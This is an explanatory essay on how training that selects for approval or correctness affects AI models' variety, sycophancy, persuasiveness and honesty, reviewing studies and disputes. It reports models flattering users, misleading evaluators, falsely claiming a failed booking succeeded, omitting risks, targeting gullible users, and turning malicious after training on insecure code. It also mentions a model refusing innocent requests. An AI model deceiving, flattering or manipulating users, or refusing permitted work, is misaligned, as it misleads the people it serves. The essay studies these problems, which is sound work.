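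Their remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke, so the most typical reply becomes a varied list rather than a single stock joke. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did, and larger models benefited more. When the researchers asked for the name of a US state, ordinary prompting kept producing California and Texas, while the probabilities given under the new prompt came close to how often each state appears in a large training corpus.

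Asking for probabilities may not be what makes Verbalized Sampling work. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for many answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage when asked for a list and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. These questions are quite different from creative writing, where the method had the strongest results in its own tests. Still, both papers show that a trained model can produce much more variety than it does by default.

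### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Loss of variety matters differently when a program can check the answers. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred can solve it in some sense, but a user who asks once will probably get a wrong answer. Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For that model and problem, the chance of success is 1% with one attempt and 92% with 256.

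Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows one run of Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics.

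| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce. On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model also gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound.

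Reduced randomness explains only part of the loss. Raising the trained model's temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over possible tokens, helped slightly but did not bring it up to the base model's level. Adding a small KL penalty to keep the model closer to its starting point left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The penalty also failed to preserve variety in Kirk and colleagues' experiment.

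The evidence that training removes abilities is weaker than the evidence that it adds few new ones. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same competition problems, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test set. On an easier set, all six scored slightly higher than the base model. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not.

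In the table, much of the loss of variety appears to come late in training. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rises by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, while pass@256 falls by more than 4 points. This fits *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which attributes the collapse to training for too long.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the larger conclusion. It argues that reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. This is plausible because training can reinforce only the solutions it samples, and practice on easier problems may make a solution to a harder one common enough to be sampled.

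Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose the base model would find a certain proof once in a million attempts, and training raises that to one in two. Under the tilting formula this is only reweighting, since the proof already had some probability, but measured by pass@256 it is a new ability, because the base model would almost never find the proof in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would solve any problem. They also leave open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model. By their measure, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning was the clearest way to add abilities, and it raised pass@k at every k they tested.

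### When less variety is better

Training raises pass@1 by concentrating probability, and a higher pass@1 helps users who want one answer to a mathematics problem. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions of the KL penalty on mathematics and found that the usual one worked better, probably because the reversed one kept the outputs too random. Kirk and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF performed better than those trained only with supervised fine-tuning on instructions very unlike the training data. They therefore suggest RLHF for chat assistants, which receive varied requests, and supervised fine-tuning alone for work that needs varied outputs, such as writing stories.

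Another benefit, according to Lambert, is that reinforcement learning can often leave a model's older skills undisturbed, because it only has to find some high-reward region. In supervised training on new material, the model has to cover everything in the new data, which can pull probability away from what it already does well.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that mode collapse might be desirable for safety. They want to use models to predict what people would write, and a model that spreads its probability widely will often write things no human would. But the answer a model settles on may be a bad one. They give the example of a model trained to avoid harm that refuses even innocent requests.

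Concentration also makes further selection less useful. Best-of-n needs candidates that differ, and *PRISM* (2026) notes that repeated solution patterns limit what a model gains from more samples. Some recent training methods therefore give extra reward for rare correct solutions.

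## Does selection for approval make text less truthful?

Selection for approval could make answers less accurate, because people tend to rate an answer higher when it agrees with them or sounds convincing. It could also make inaccurate answers more persuasive. These effects need separate evidence, because an answer can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Researchers can measure accuracy by checking answers against the facts, but they can measure persuasiveness only by having people read the answers and decide what to believe.

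### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* means winning a user's approval in unwanted ways, often by going along with a mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. Their accuracy on factual questions fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time when users questioned its correct answers.

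The researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data to find out whether human ratings encourage this. They used GPT-4 to record how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the human choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

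Strong optimisation can magnify an effect of that size, as in the example of the ten bedtime stories. It boosts truthfulness in the same way, so the outcome depends on which feature the scorer weighs more heavily when the two conflict.

Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-n sampling to a version of Claude 1.3, with n up to 32 and Claude 2's reward model as the scorer. As n grew, the selected answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. On these two measures, selection for approval made the text more truthful. But the improvement could have been larger, because the same reward model chose consistently less sycophantic answers when the researchers gave it a conversation that began with a request for truthful answers.

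Reinforcement learning had a different effect. During Claude 2's training, the model repeated the poem mistakes more often and its feedback became more biased. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, so we can't attribute the difference to the optimisation method alone. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began.

In a harder test, the researchers prompted a model to agree convincingly with each of 266 misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers for each, and selected the one Claude 2's reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers failed to correct the user. A perfect scorer, which always picks a truthful answer if there is one, would have failed on about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the model had produced a correction, but the reward model scored a falsehood higher. This is an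 example of the winner's curse, though the conditions were unusually bad because the prompt asked for persuasive falsehoods.

The same reward model scored such falsehoods above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the falsehood, although for the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. The apparent preference for falsehood was therefore partly a preference for explanation. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and had no internet access, so they were judging which answer sounded right.

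Later evidence suggests that ratings are only part of the cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 open models from five families at successive stages of training. Models trained only on raw text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did so to some extent. Further training includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so the habit can probably appear before any training on preferences. The examples may contain the habit, especially if developers chose them because raters liked them.

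Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers. A model that changes its answer after an objection may seem servile to one user and open-minded to another.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

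The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial alone. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

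A small example shows how adding a useful signal can cause this. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the main reward and 0 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0 and 1.5. The frank answer scores higher on the main reward alone, but if the developer averages the two scores, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.5. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company did not publish the weights it gave each signal or report a training run without the new one, so we can't tell how much the user ratings contributed.

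OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, but none of those it used to decide on deployment specifically measured sycophancy. Trials with a small number of users also looked good, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, so a model trained to earn those ratings would tend to do well even if it had become less honest. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over problems such as deception or hallucination even when user trials look good.

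In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". The episode is good evidence that selecting for approval can reward insincere encouragement in a real product. It is weaker evidence that such selection increases factual errors, because neither statement includes a measurement of factual accuracy.

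### Do people believe more wrong answers?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested persuasion directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge answers that models wrote before and after RLHF. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

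For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

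| | Reading, specialised reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The model's arguments for wrong answers, which had often contradicted themselves, became more consistent after training, and evaluators found their invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. One of them passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The initial model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluators' first test. Evaluators spent at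 least as long on the trained models' outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

#### The dispute over the training set-up

Wen and colleagues presented these results as a consequence of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of them to major bugs. They found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, although the passages average about 5,000, so for most questions the model couldn't see the information it needed. The reward models received no passage. The initial model was also biased toward answer B, choosing it 88.5% of the time.

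If neither the model nor the scorer can see the evidence, the model has to guess, and the scorer can reward only arguments that sound right. Training can then raise the reward mainly by making the arguments more persuasive.

The reviewers repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but used a newer model that could read whole passages, gave those passages to both the model and the scorer, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose with reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

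This doesn't fully explain the original result. The reviewers also tried removing most of the text again while keeping their other changes. Accuracy was much lower than in the corrected version, but they still didn't see reward rise while accuracy fell. The older model or the order of answer and reasoning may therefore have contributed to the original pattern. The reviewers didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain models in the other two set-ups.

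The original researchers replied that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones. They said they withheld the passage from the specialised reward model to imitate people without time to check a long article. They stand by their claim of unintended deception, but now describe the experiment as a "model organism", a model built to study a problem. The reviewers object that the paper mentioned neither the shortened passages nor the missing ones, and presented its training as standard.

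This dispute doesn't change the human measurements, which the reviewers didn't test. Evaluators did accept more wrong answers after the training. But we can no longer use the reading results to estimate how often ordinary RLHF has this effect or how large the effect is. They support the narrower claim that training can make wrong answers more convincing when neither the model nor the scorer can see the evidence.

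The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off the problem description in only about 30% of cases, and the reviewers say they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect. The reward was crude, but it resembled the evaluators' own method of writing a few simple tests. Its correlation with their judgements was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators.

### Competing for an audience

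Wen and colleagues paid evaluators to be right, but customers and voters can choose whatever appeals to them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win over such audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them as each of 20 people with different biographies. The first training method, fine-tuning on selected outputs, used the version the majority preferred. The second method, *text feedback*, also trained the model to predict the simulated audience's comments on both versions. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o then compared their messages with the source material and flagged misrepresentation or disinformation.

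The table shows the results for text feedback. Approval is the trained model's win rate against the original model, in percentage points above 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in approval | Messages flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
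| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The most striking increase is Qwen's on social media, which is 188.6% in relative terms, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's posts on the same task became more accurate. Some of the other changes are too small to interpret. For example, each test used 1,024 items, so Qwen's sales figures correspond to about 9 misleading pitches before training and 13 after. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but the gain comes from the first training method and the rise from the second.

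Most of the gain in approval must have come from something other than false claims, perhaps livelier writing. Llama's pitches won about 6 percentage points more often, but the share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points, which couldn't explain most of the gain even if every additional misleading pitch had won all its comparisons. The falsehoods El and Zou describe look like by-products of the livelier writing. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing changed the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

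The simulated audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't check the watch case against its description. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and may penalise fabrications. The results also depended on how they described the audience. When they replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average, but disinformation in elections did not change on average.

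In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result. The gain in persuasion therefore carried over to human readers, but the test didn't measure whether they preferred the misleading pitches in particular.

The automated judge adds more uncertainty. El and Zou checked its labels by hand on 100 examples and mostly agreed with them, but each type of problem had only ten negative examples. Ten examples are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1%, which would be about as high as some of the rates in the table.

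### Targeting susceptible users

A chatbot often learns something about the person who will rate its answer, and training can teach it to use that information. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeated the training several times, each time using ratings of the latest model's conversations.

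In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error. They couldn't see the tool and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them, falsely, that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, which measured persuasion, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more of the simulated users took the harmful action, which also changed the feedback the model was trained on.

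The researchers then used a mix of two kinds of users for conversations that resembled therapy. Only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, yet the model learned to encourage such behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify them using background details, such as a description of the user as gullible. The effect also appeared when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

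The tilting formula helps explain why being a small minority did not protect these users. It applies to each prompt separately, so if the prompt reveals that a user is susceptible, the optimal answer depends only on how *that* user would rate it. The share of susceptible users affects how often they appear in training, but not which answer is optimal for them. If the prompt did not reveal who was susceptible, the model would have to give everyone the same answers, and harmful encouragement would lose approval from 98% of users.

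Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Filtering out harmful conversations with an automated judge often worked better, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming success and began talking users out of their trips instead. Standard sycophancy tests often showed little change even in the most harmful models, and the difference from the original model disappeared when 2% of users were susceptible.

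The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward harm. The researchers also call the setting with the uncertain users unrealistic. The experiments show what training on exploitable ratings can do, but not how many people would give such ratings. A model has less room to target paid annotators, because it usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate its answer.

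Carroll co-wrote both this paper and the review of the disputed RLHF experiment. He and his fellow reviewers accept that training on users' own ratings has already led products to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how much standard training on annotators' ratings has this effect.

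## What does a model infer from being asked for exceptional work?

Asking for a high rating can lead a model to write like a confident specialist if such people wrote most of the highly rated answers in its training data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a request for exceptional work can also lead a model to infer an author the user didn't want, and that this risk grows with the quality requested.

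Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a program that predicts what a camera will show. The camera stands for the whole process that turned events into training text, from people posting online to developers collecting and filtering the pages. Given a prompt, a good predictor estimates which states of the world would most probably have led to that text, then continues it accordingly. This inference can run backwards in time. For example, a report that people will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure is already there. But because a prompt can supply only text, a developer can condition on a document that claims to prove a theorem, but not on the proof being correct.

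They tried this on text-davinci-003 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that there was no single solution, as a real article with that title probably would. When they labelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that there was a full solution. They could not tell whether this was its best attempt or just a document with bigger claims.

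### Who would write something this good?

A model prompted for an exceptionally strong game of chess may infer that a computer played it. In 1990, the most likely players of such a game were exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same shift in other fields as AI systems improve and write more of the text online. They saw a hint of this in text-davinci-002, which ended an essay on the future of AI by crediting "an AI writer", although its further training may have made it more likely to describe itself that way.

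Text that appears exceptional may also be fiction or parody. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious book or of an April Fools' Day post. In an informal test, text-davinci-002 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. A model that treats text from the future as fiction will answer a request for next decade's research with science fiction. But the test is weak evidence, because the model also accepted an article about snow in New York in July.

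Hubinger and colleagues worry most that a model will imitate a manipulative AI author. Suppose a developer asks for a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated one year from now. Human researchers are very unlikely to find one that quickly, but a powerful AI with its own aims might publish something that looks like a solution to manipulate its readers. If the model treats this as the more likely explanation, it will write what it predicts such an AI would write. It can do this without having seen text by a real malign AI, as long as it has learned that one could exist.

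Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example of a model filling in such a character. When they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a common goal of runaway AI systems in stories. They find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal. But their prompt had already implied a scheming AI. Whether a request for excellent work would also imply one depends on the probabilities involved.

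The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. Suppose a model has learned that honest researchers write 99% of papers on some topic, authors of fiction or parody write 1%, and manipulative AI systems write one in 100,000. Each cell gives the chance that a paper from that source would fit the request, followed by the probability of that source given the request.

| Source | A competent paper | A complete solution | A complete solution, with detailed confirmation from experts |
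|---|---|---|---|
| Honest researcher | 0.5 → 99.98% | 0.000001 → 0.1% | 0.0000005 → 5% |
| Fiction or parody | 0.01 → 0.02% | 0.1 → 98.9% | 0.000001 → 0.1% |
| Manipulative AI | 1 → 0.002% | 1 → 1% | 1 → 95% |

For the complete solution, parody gets a weight of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the AI gets 0.00001 and the researcher gets about 0.000001, so parody is by far the most likely source. Adding expert confirmation nearly rules out parody, because few parodists would go to that trouble. But the example assumes that the AI can fake the confirmation, so the AI becomes the most likely source.

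The AI becomes the more likely source of the text once the researcher's chance of meeting the request falls below about one in 100,000, which is the AI's initial share. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar limit. If a malign superintelligence could fake any evidence, then a model given a request less probable than the existence of such a system should, on average, produce that system's output. Both limits depend on the probabilities the model has learned, which may differ from the developer's.

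Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the result depends heavily on them. If the AI's share were one in a billion, the researcher's probability in the last column would be 98%. It would also be 98% if the share stayed at one in 100,000 but only one in 10,000 of the AI's papers fitted the request.

Hubinger and colleagues consider parody a fairly minor problem. Developers could attach dates and web addresses to the training text, then specify a reliable source in the prompt. To make an AI author less likely, they could write a prompt describing a world in which a disaster had destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This wouldn't help if the model treated the news of the disaster as a fake by an existing malign AI. A simpler precaution is to try increasingly improbable requests and stop when the output no longer improves, since going further adds risk without benefit.

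### Which condition does a reward stand for?

A prompt states its condition in words, whereas RLHF leaves the condition implicit in the reward. According to the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, RLHF produces a predictor conditioned on some description of the text, not an agent with goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this plausible but uncertain. If the hypothesis is true, developers can look for a reward that corresponds to a safe condition. If training instead produces an agent that pursues its own objective, changing the condition may not change that objective.

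Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition they have trained into the model. A reward for helpfulness could correspond to "this text is helpful", but also to "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a model could satisfy a reward for beautiful images by predicting a sycophantic author who wants the rater's approval. Such an author would also do well on a helpfulness reward. If all three descriptions predict the same highly rated answers, training leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the base model.

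Flawed ratings can make the wrong description of the author more probable. Suppose the base model assigns a sincerely helpful author ten times the probability of one who seeks approval, but raters approve 60% of the helpful author's answers and 90% of the approval-seeker's. Each approved answer multiplies the odds in favour of the approval-seeker by 1.5. After ten independent approvals, the approval-seeker is nearly six times as likely as the helpful author. The trained model might then flatter users even on subjects that the ratings never covered.

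Hubinger and colleagues suggest rewards with a clearer meaning. A rater could estimate the probability that a text has some property, such as being helpful, and the developer could use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. With β = 1, the trained model matches the base model conditioned on the rater's judgement that the text has the property, as in the earlier example of inoffensive text. A text with an 80% chance of being helpful then gets four times the weight of one with a 20% chance. If the developer used the probabilities themselves as rewards, the first text would get only about 1.8 times the weight of the second, and this weighting doesn't correspond to any obvious condition.

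When this isn't possible, they recommend at least bounding the reward, which limits how far the model can move from the base distribution. If rewards range from 0 to 3 and β = 1, tilting can change the odds between two texts by a factor of at most e³, or about 20. A strange text that the base model writes once for every million ordinary ones can then appear at most about once for every 50,000. Without a bound, a high enough score could make it the usual answer.

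Neither method fully solves the identification problem. With a log-probability reward, developers know they are conditioning on a rater's judgement, but an AI that pretends convincingly to help receives the same judgement as one that really helps.

### Is the trained model still a predictor?

Hubinger and colleagues describe how RLHF could turn a predictor into an agent. To predict people, a base model needs some ability to represent plans and goals. RLHF might at first make it predict what a very helpful person would write. But because the model no longer has to predict anyone else, further training could gradually remove its other predictive abilities and use the planning ability directly to choose its outputs.

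The other possibility is that RLHF produces an agent with some simple goal, which works out for itself what earns reward and provides it for as long as that serves the goal. This could happen if training favours simple solutions. A prompt supplies its condition from outside, while RLHF has to build the condition into the weights, and the agent may take less information to specify than the right kind of helpful author.

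These arguments are theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues offer no experiment that shows either change. They think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if the result of training depends strongly on where it starts, because RLHF starts from what they believe is a predictor. Mixing ordinary text prediction into RLHF, or using a KL penalty, should also help preserve the model's general ability to predict.

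However, the KL penalties used in practice may be too weak for the Bayesian reading to hold. The proof by Korbak and colleagues concerns training that converges under an explicit penalty, and Hubinger and colleagues don't think it covers runs that developers stop early. A commenter on *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that practical penalties are much weaker than the theory needs, so training may resemble updating on 50 copies of each example. The commenter calls this a "vague understanding" and gives no measurements.

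The tilting formula shows how much such a difference would matter. With log-probability rewards and β = 1/50, each text's weight is its approval probability to the power 50. A text with a 99% chance of approval would normally get 1.1 times the weight of one with a 90% chance, but now it gets about 117 times. The result is still a Bayesian update, but it conditions on 50 independent raters all approving, which is much less likely than what the developer meant to ask for.

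Hubinger and colleagues also propose careful conditioning as a safety plan, in which developers would have predictive models write the safety research that humans might produce in favourable circumstances. Critics argue that the plan works only if models generalise almost exactly as the theory describes. They also doubt that developers can know which condition a prompt creates. If developers try many prompts and keep those with the best outputs, they are again selecting for apparent quality, and the plan loses its advantage over RLHF.

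Another criticism is that if models are restricted to human-like work, developers would have to wait for larger models to get the same usefulness, and larger models may be more dangerous. A defender of the approach expects larger models to arrive anyway and wants to understand the risks of prediction before they do. One critic who rejects the plan still thinks it may be worth adjusting training on the assumption that models generalise somewhat as if by conditioning.

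### Does training select a character?

More recently, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a related idea, which they call the *persona selection model*. On this account, a base model learns from its original training text to imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Further training then selects among these personas, because each example acts as evidence about the assistant's character and makes the model more likely to imitate personas who would have given that answer.

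This would explain some odd results that Marks and colleagues cite from Betley and colleagues (2025). A model trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm humans, and another, trained to use archaic bird names, claimed that the United States had 38 states. Someone who plants security holes is more likely than average to be malicious, and someone who uses the old bird names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour did not appear, presumably because following a request is not a sign of malice.

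A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* objected that the theory could equally have explained a model that stayed well-meaning after training on insecure code, since most people who write such code are merely careless. A co-author replied that the training examples looked deliberate, estimating that about a sixth of them included an unrequested command that opens files to every user. The co-author added that the theory predicts only that the trained model will be more malicious than the original, and that malicious answers are still rare after such training.

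Suppose one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, and that malicious programmers plant such holes half the time while others leave them 5% of the time. Finding a hole then makes malice about ten times as likely, but still only about 1% likely. So we can use the theory to predict the direction of the change, but not its size unless we know what the base model has learned about programmers. The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away, and wanted to see surprising predictions made in advance.

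A more direct test is to change the characters a model learns about in training. Marks and colleagues report that when Tice and colleagues (2026) added extra descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to a model's original training text, the finished assistant behaved worse, and that extra descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. These results support the idea that a model's later behaviour depends on the characters it already knows. But the experiments didn't involve requests for improbably good work, so they don't test the argument about chess players and manipulative AI authors.

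Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a language model that control its character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, the same patterns are involved whether a prompt or fine-tuning changes a trait, which suggests that fine-tuning acts partly like a prompt. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns extracted early in pretraining could still steer the finished model. Later training strengthened or weakened these patterns without replacing them, and most of the weakening happened during DPO.

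*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion. The researchers detected emotional content as accurately in the internal activity of base models as in that of models trained to follow instructions. Both papers suggest that later training reuses what a model has already learned, as the RLHF conditioning hypothesis requires. But these results don't rule out the agent that Hubinger and colleagues fear, since RLHF could also build that agent from what the model has already learned.

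Other results count against the strictest version of the hypothesis, in which a trained model is still purely a predictor. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that assigned it a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and asked it to calculate how to poison a city's water supply if the coin landed tails. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

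A good predictor of fair coins would not do this. One possible explanation is that training taught the model to predict a world in which events go the way the assistant would like. That would still be conditioning, but on something the developers never meant to specify. Another is that the assistant's preferences affect the text the model writes for other characters. Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found that a small share of internal features, under 1% in one case, were specific to trained models. They conclude that the evidence does not fully support treating fine-tuning as pure conditioning.

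Marks and colleagues also describe how a model could pursue a goal that none of its characters has. If developers trained it to keep users engaged, it might learn to switch between characters until one held the user's attention. They expect that much larger amounts of later training would give such goals more opportunity to develop. Their impression is that the persona account did not become less accurate during 2025, when this training grew substantially.

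## Can the effects of selection become self-fulfilling?

A *self-fulfilling prediction* helps to bring about what it predicts. If a newspaper forecasts a run on a bank, worried customers may withdraw their money and cause one. A language model's outputs could similarly influence the events they describe or the data that later models learn from. The case that language models will make self-fulfilling forecasts is still theoretical. Researchers have proved that the effects of repeated selection compound, but they have tested this mostly on images. In language models, they have shown that a model's answers can bias the preference data for later training, and that documents about AI systems can change how a model behaves.

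### Forecasts that affect their own accuracy

A language model normally predicts text that somebody else wrote, so its predictions can be wrong. If people who begin a certain sentence about a meeting end it with "Tuesday" 70% of the time, only a prediction of 70% is accurate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that this constraint no longer applies if the model infers that it is continuing its own text. Any probability it gives "Tuesday", whether 20% or 70%, is then accurate, because the model will write "Tuesday" that often.

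This could happen in ordinary use, because a model writes each token after reading the ones it has already written. It may recognise its own text if checking the text is easier than writing it. For example, multiplying two numbers quickly shows whether they are the factors of a third, but factoring a very large number can be practically impossible. A model that wrote false factors could therefore detect the error and infer that a model wrote the document. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a minor danger, because a model that treats any continuation as correct is useless for most tasks and developers would have to fix the problem anyway.

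They worry more about predictions that influence the world. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which the chance of a bank run depends on the published forecast p:

chance of a run = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast of 30% reassures customers a little, and the chance of a run becomes about 25%. A forecast of 70% alarms them, and the chance becomes about 72%. The forecast matches the resulting chance only at 10%, 60% and 90%, the *fixed points* of the formula. If the newspaper kept replacing its forecast with the resulting chance, the forecast would approach 10% from any starting point below 60%, and 90% from any starting point above it.

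Accuracy alone doesn't favour the outcome customers would want. Accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same expected score, because each leaves the same uncertainty about the result. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. With the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the best forecast for this bank is about 97%, and publishing it makes a run about 94% likely. This forecast is slightly wrong, but it scores higher than an accurate forecast of 90% because it makes the outcome more predictable. Hubinger and colleagues, who note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones, fear that a powerful predictor would make the world more predictable in this way.

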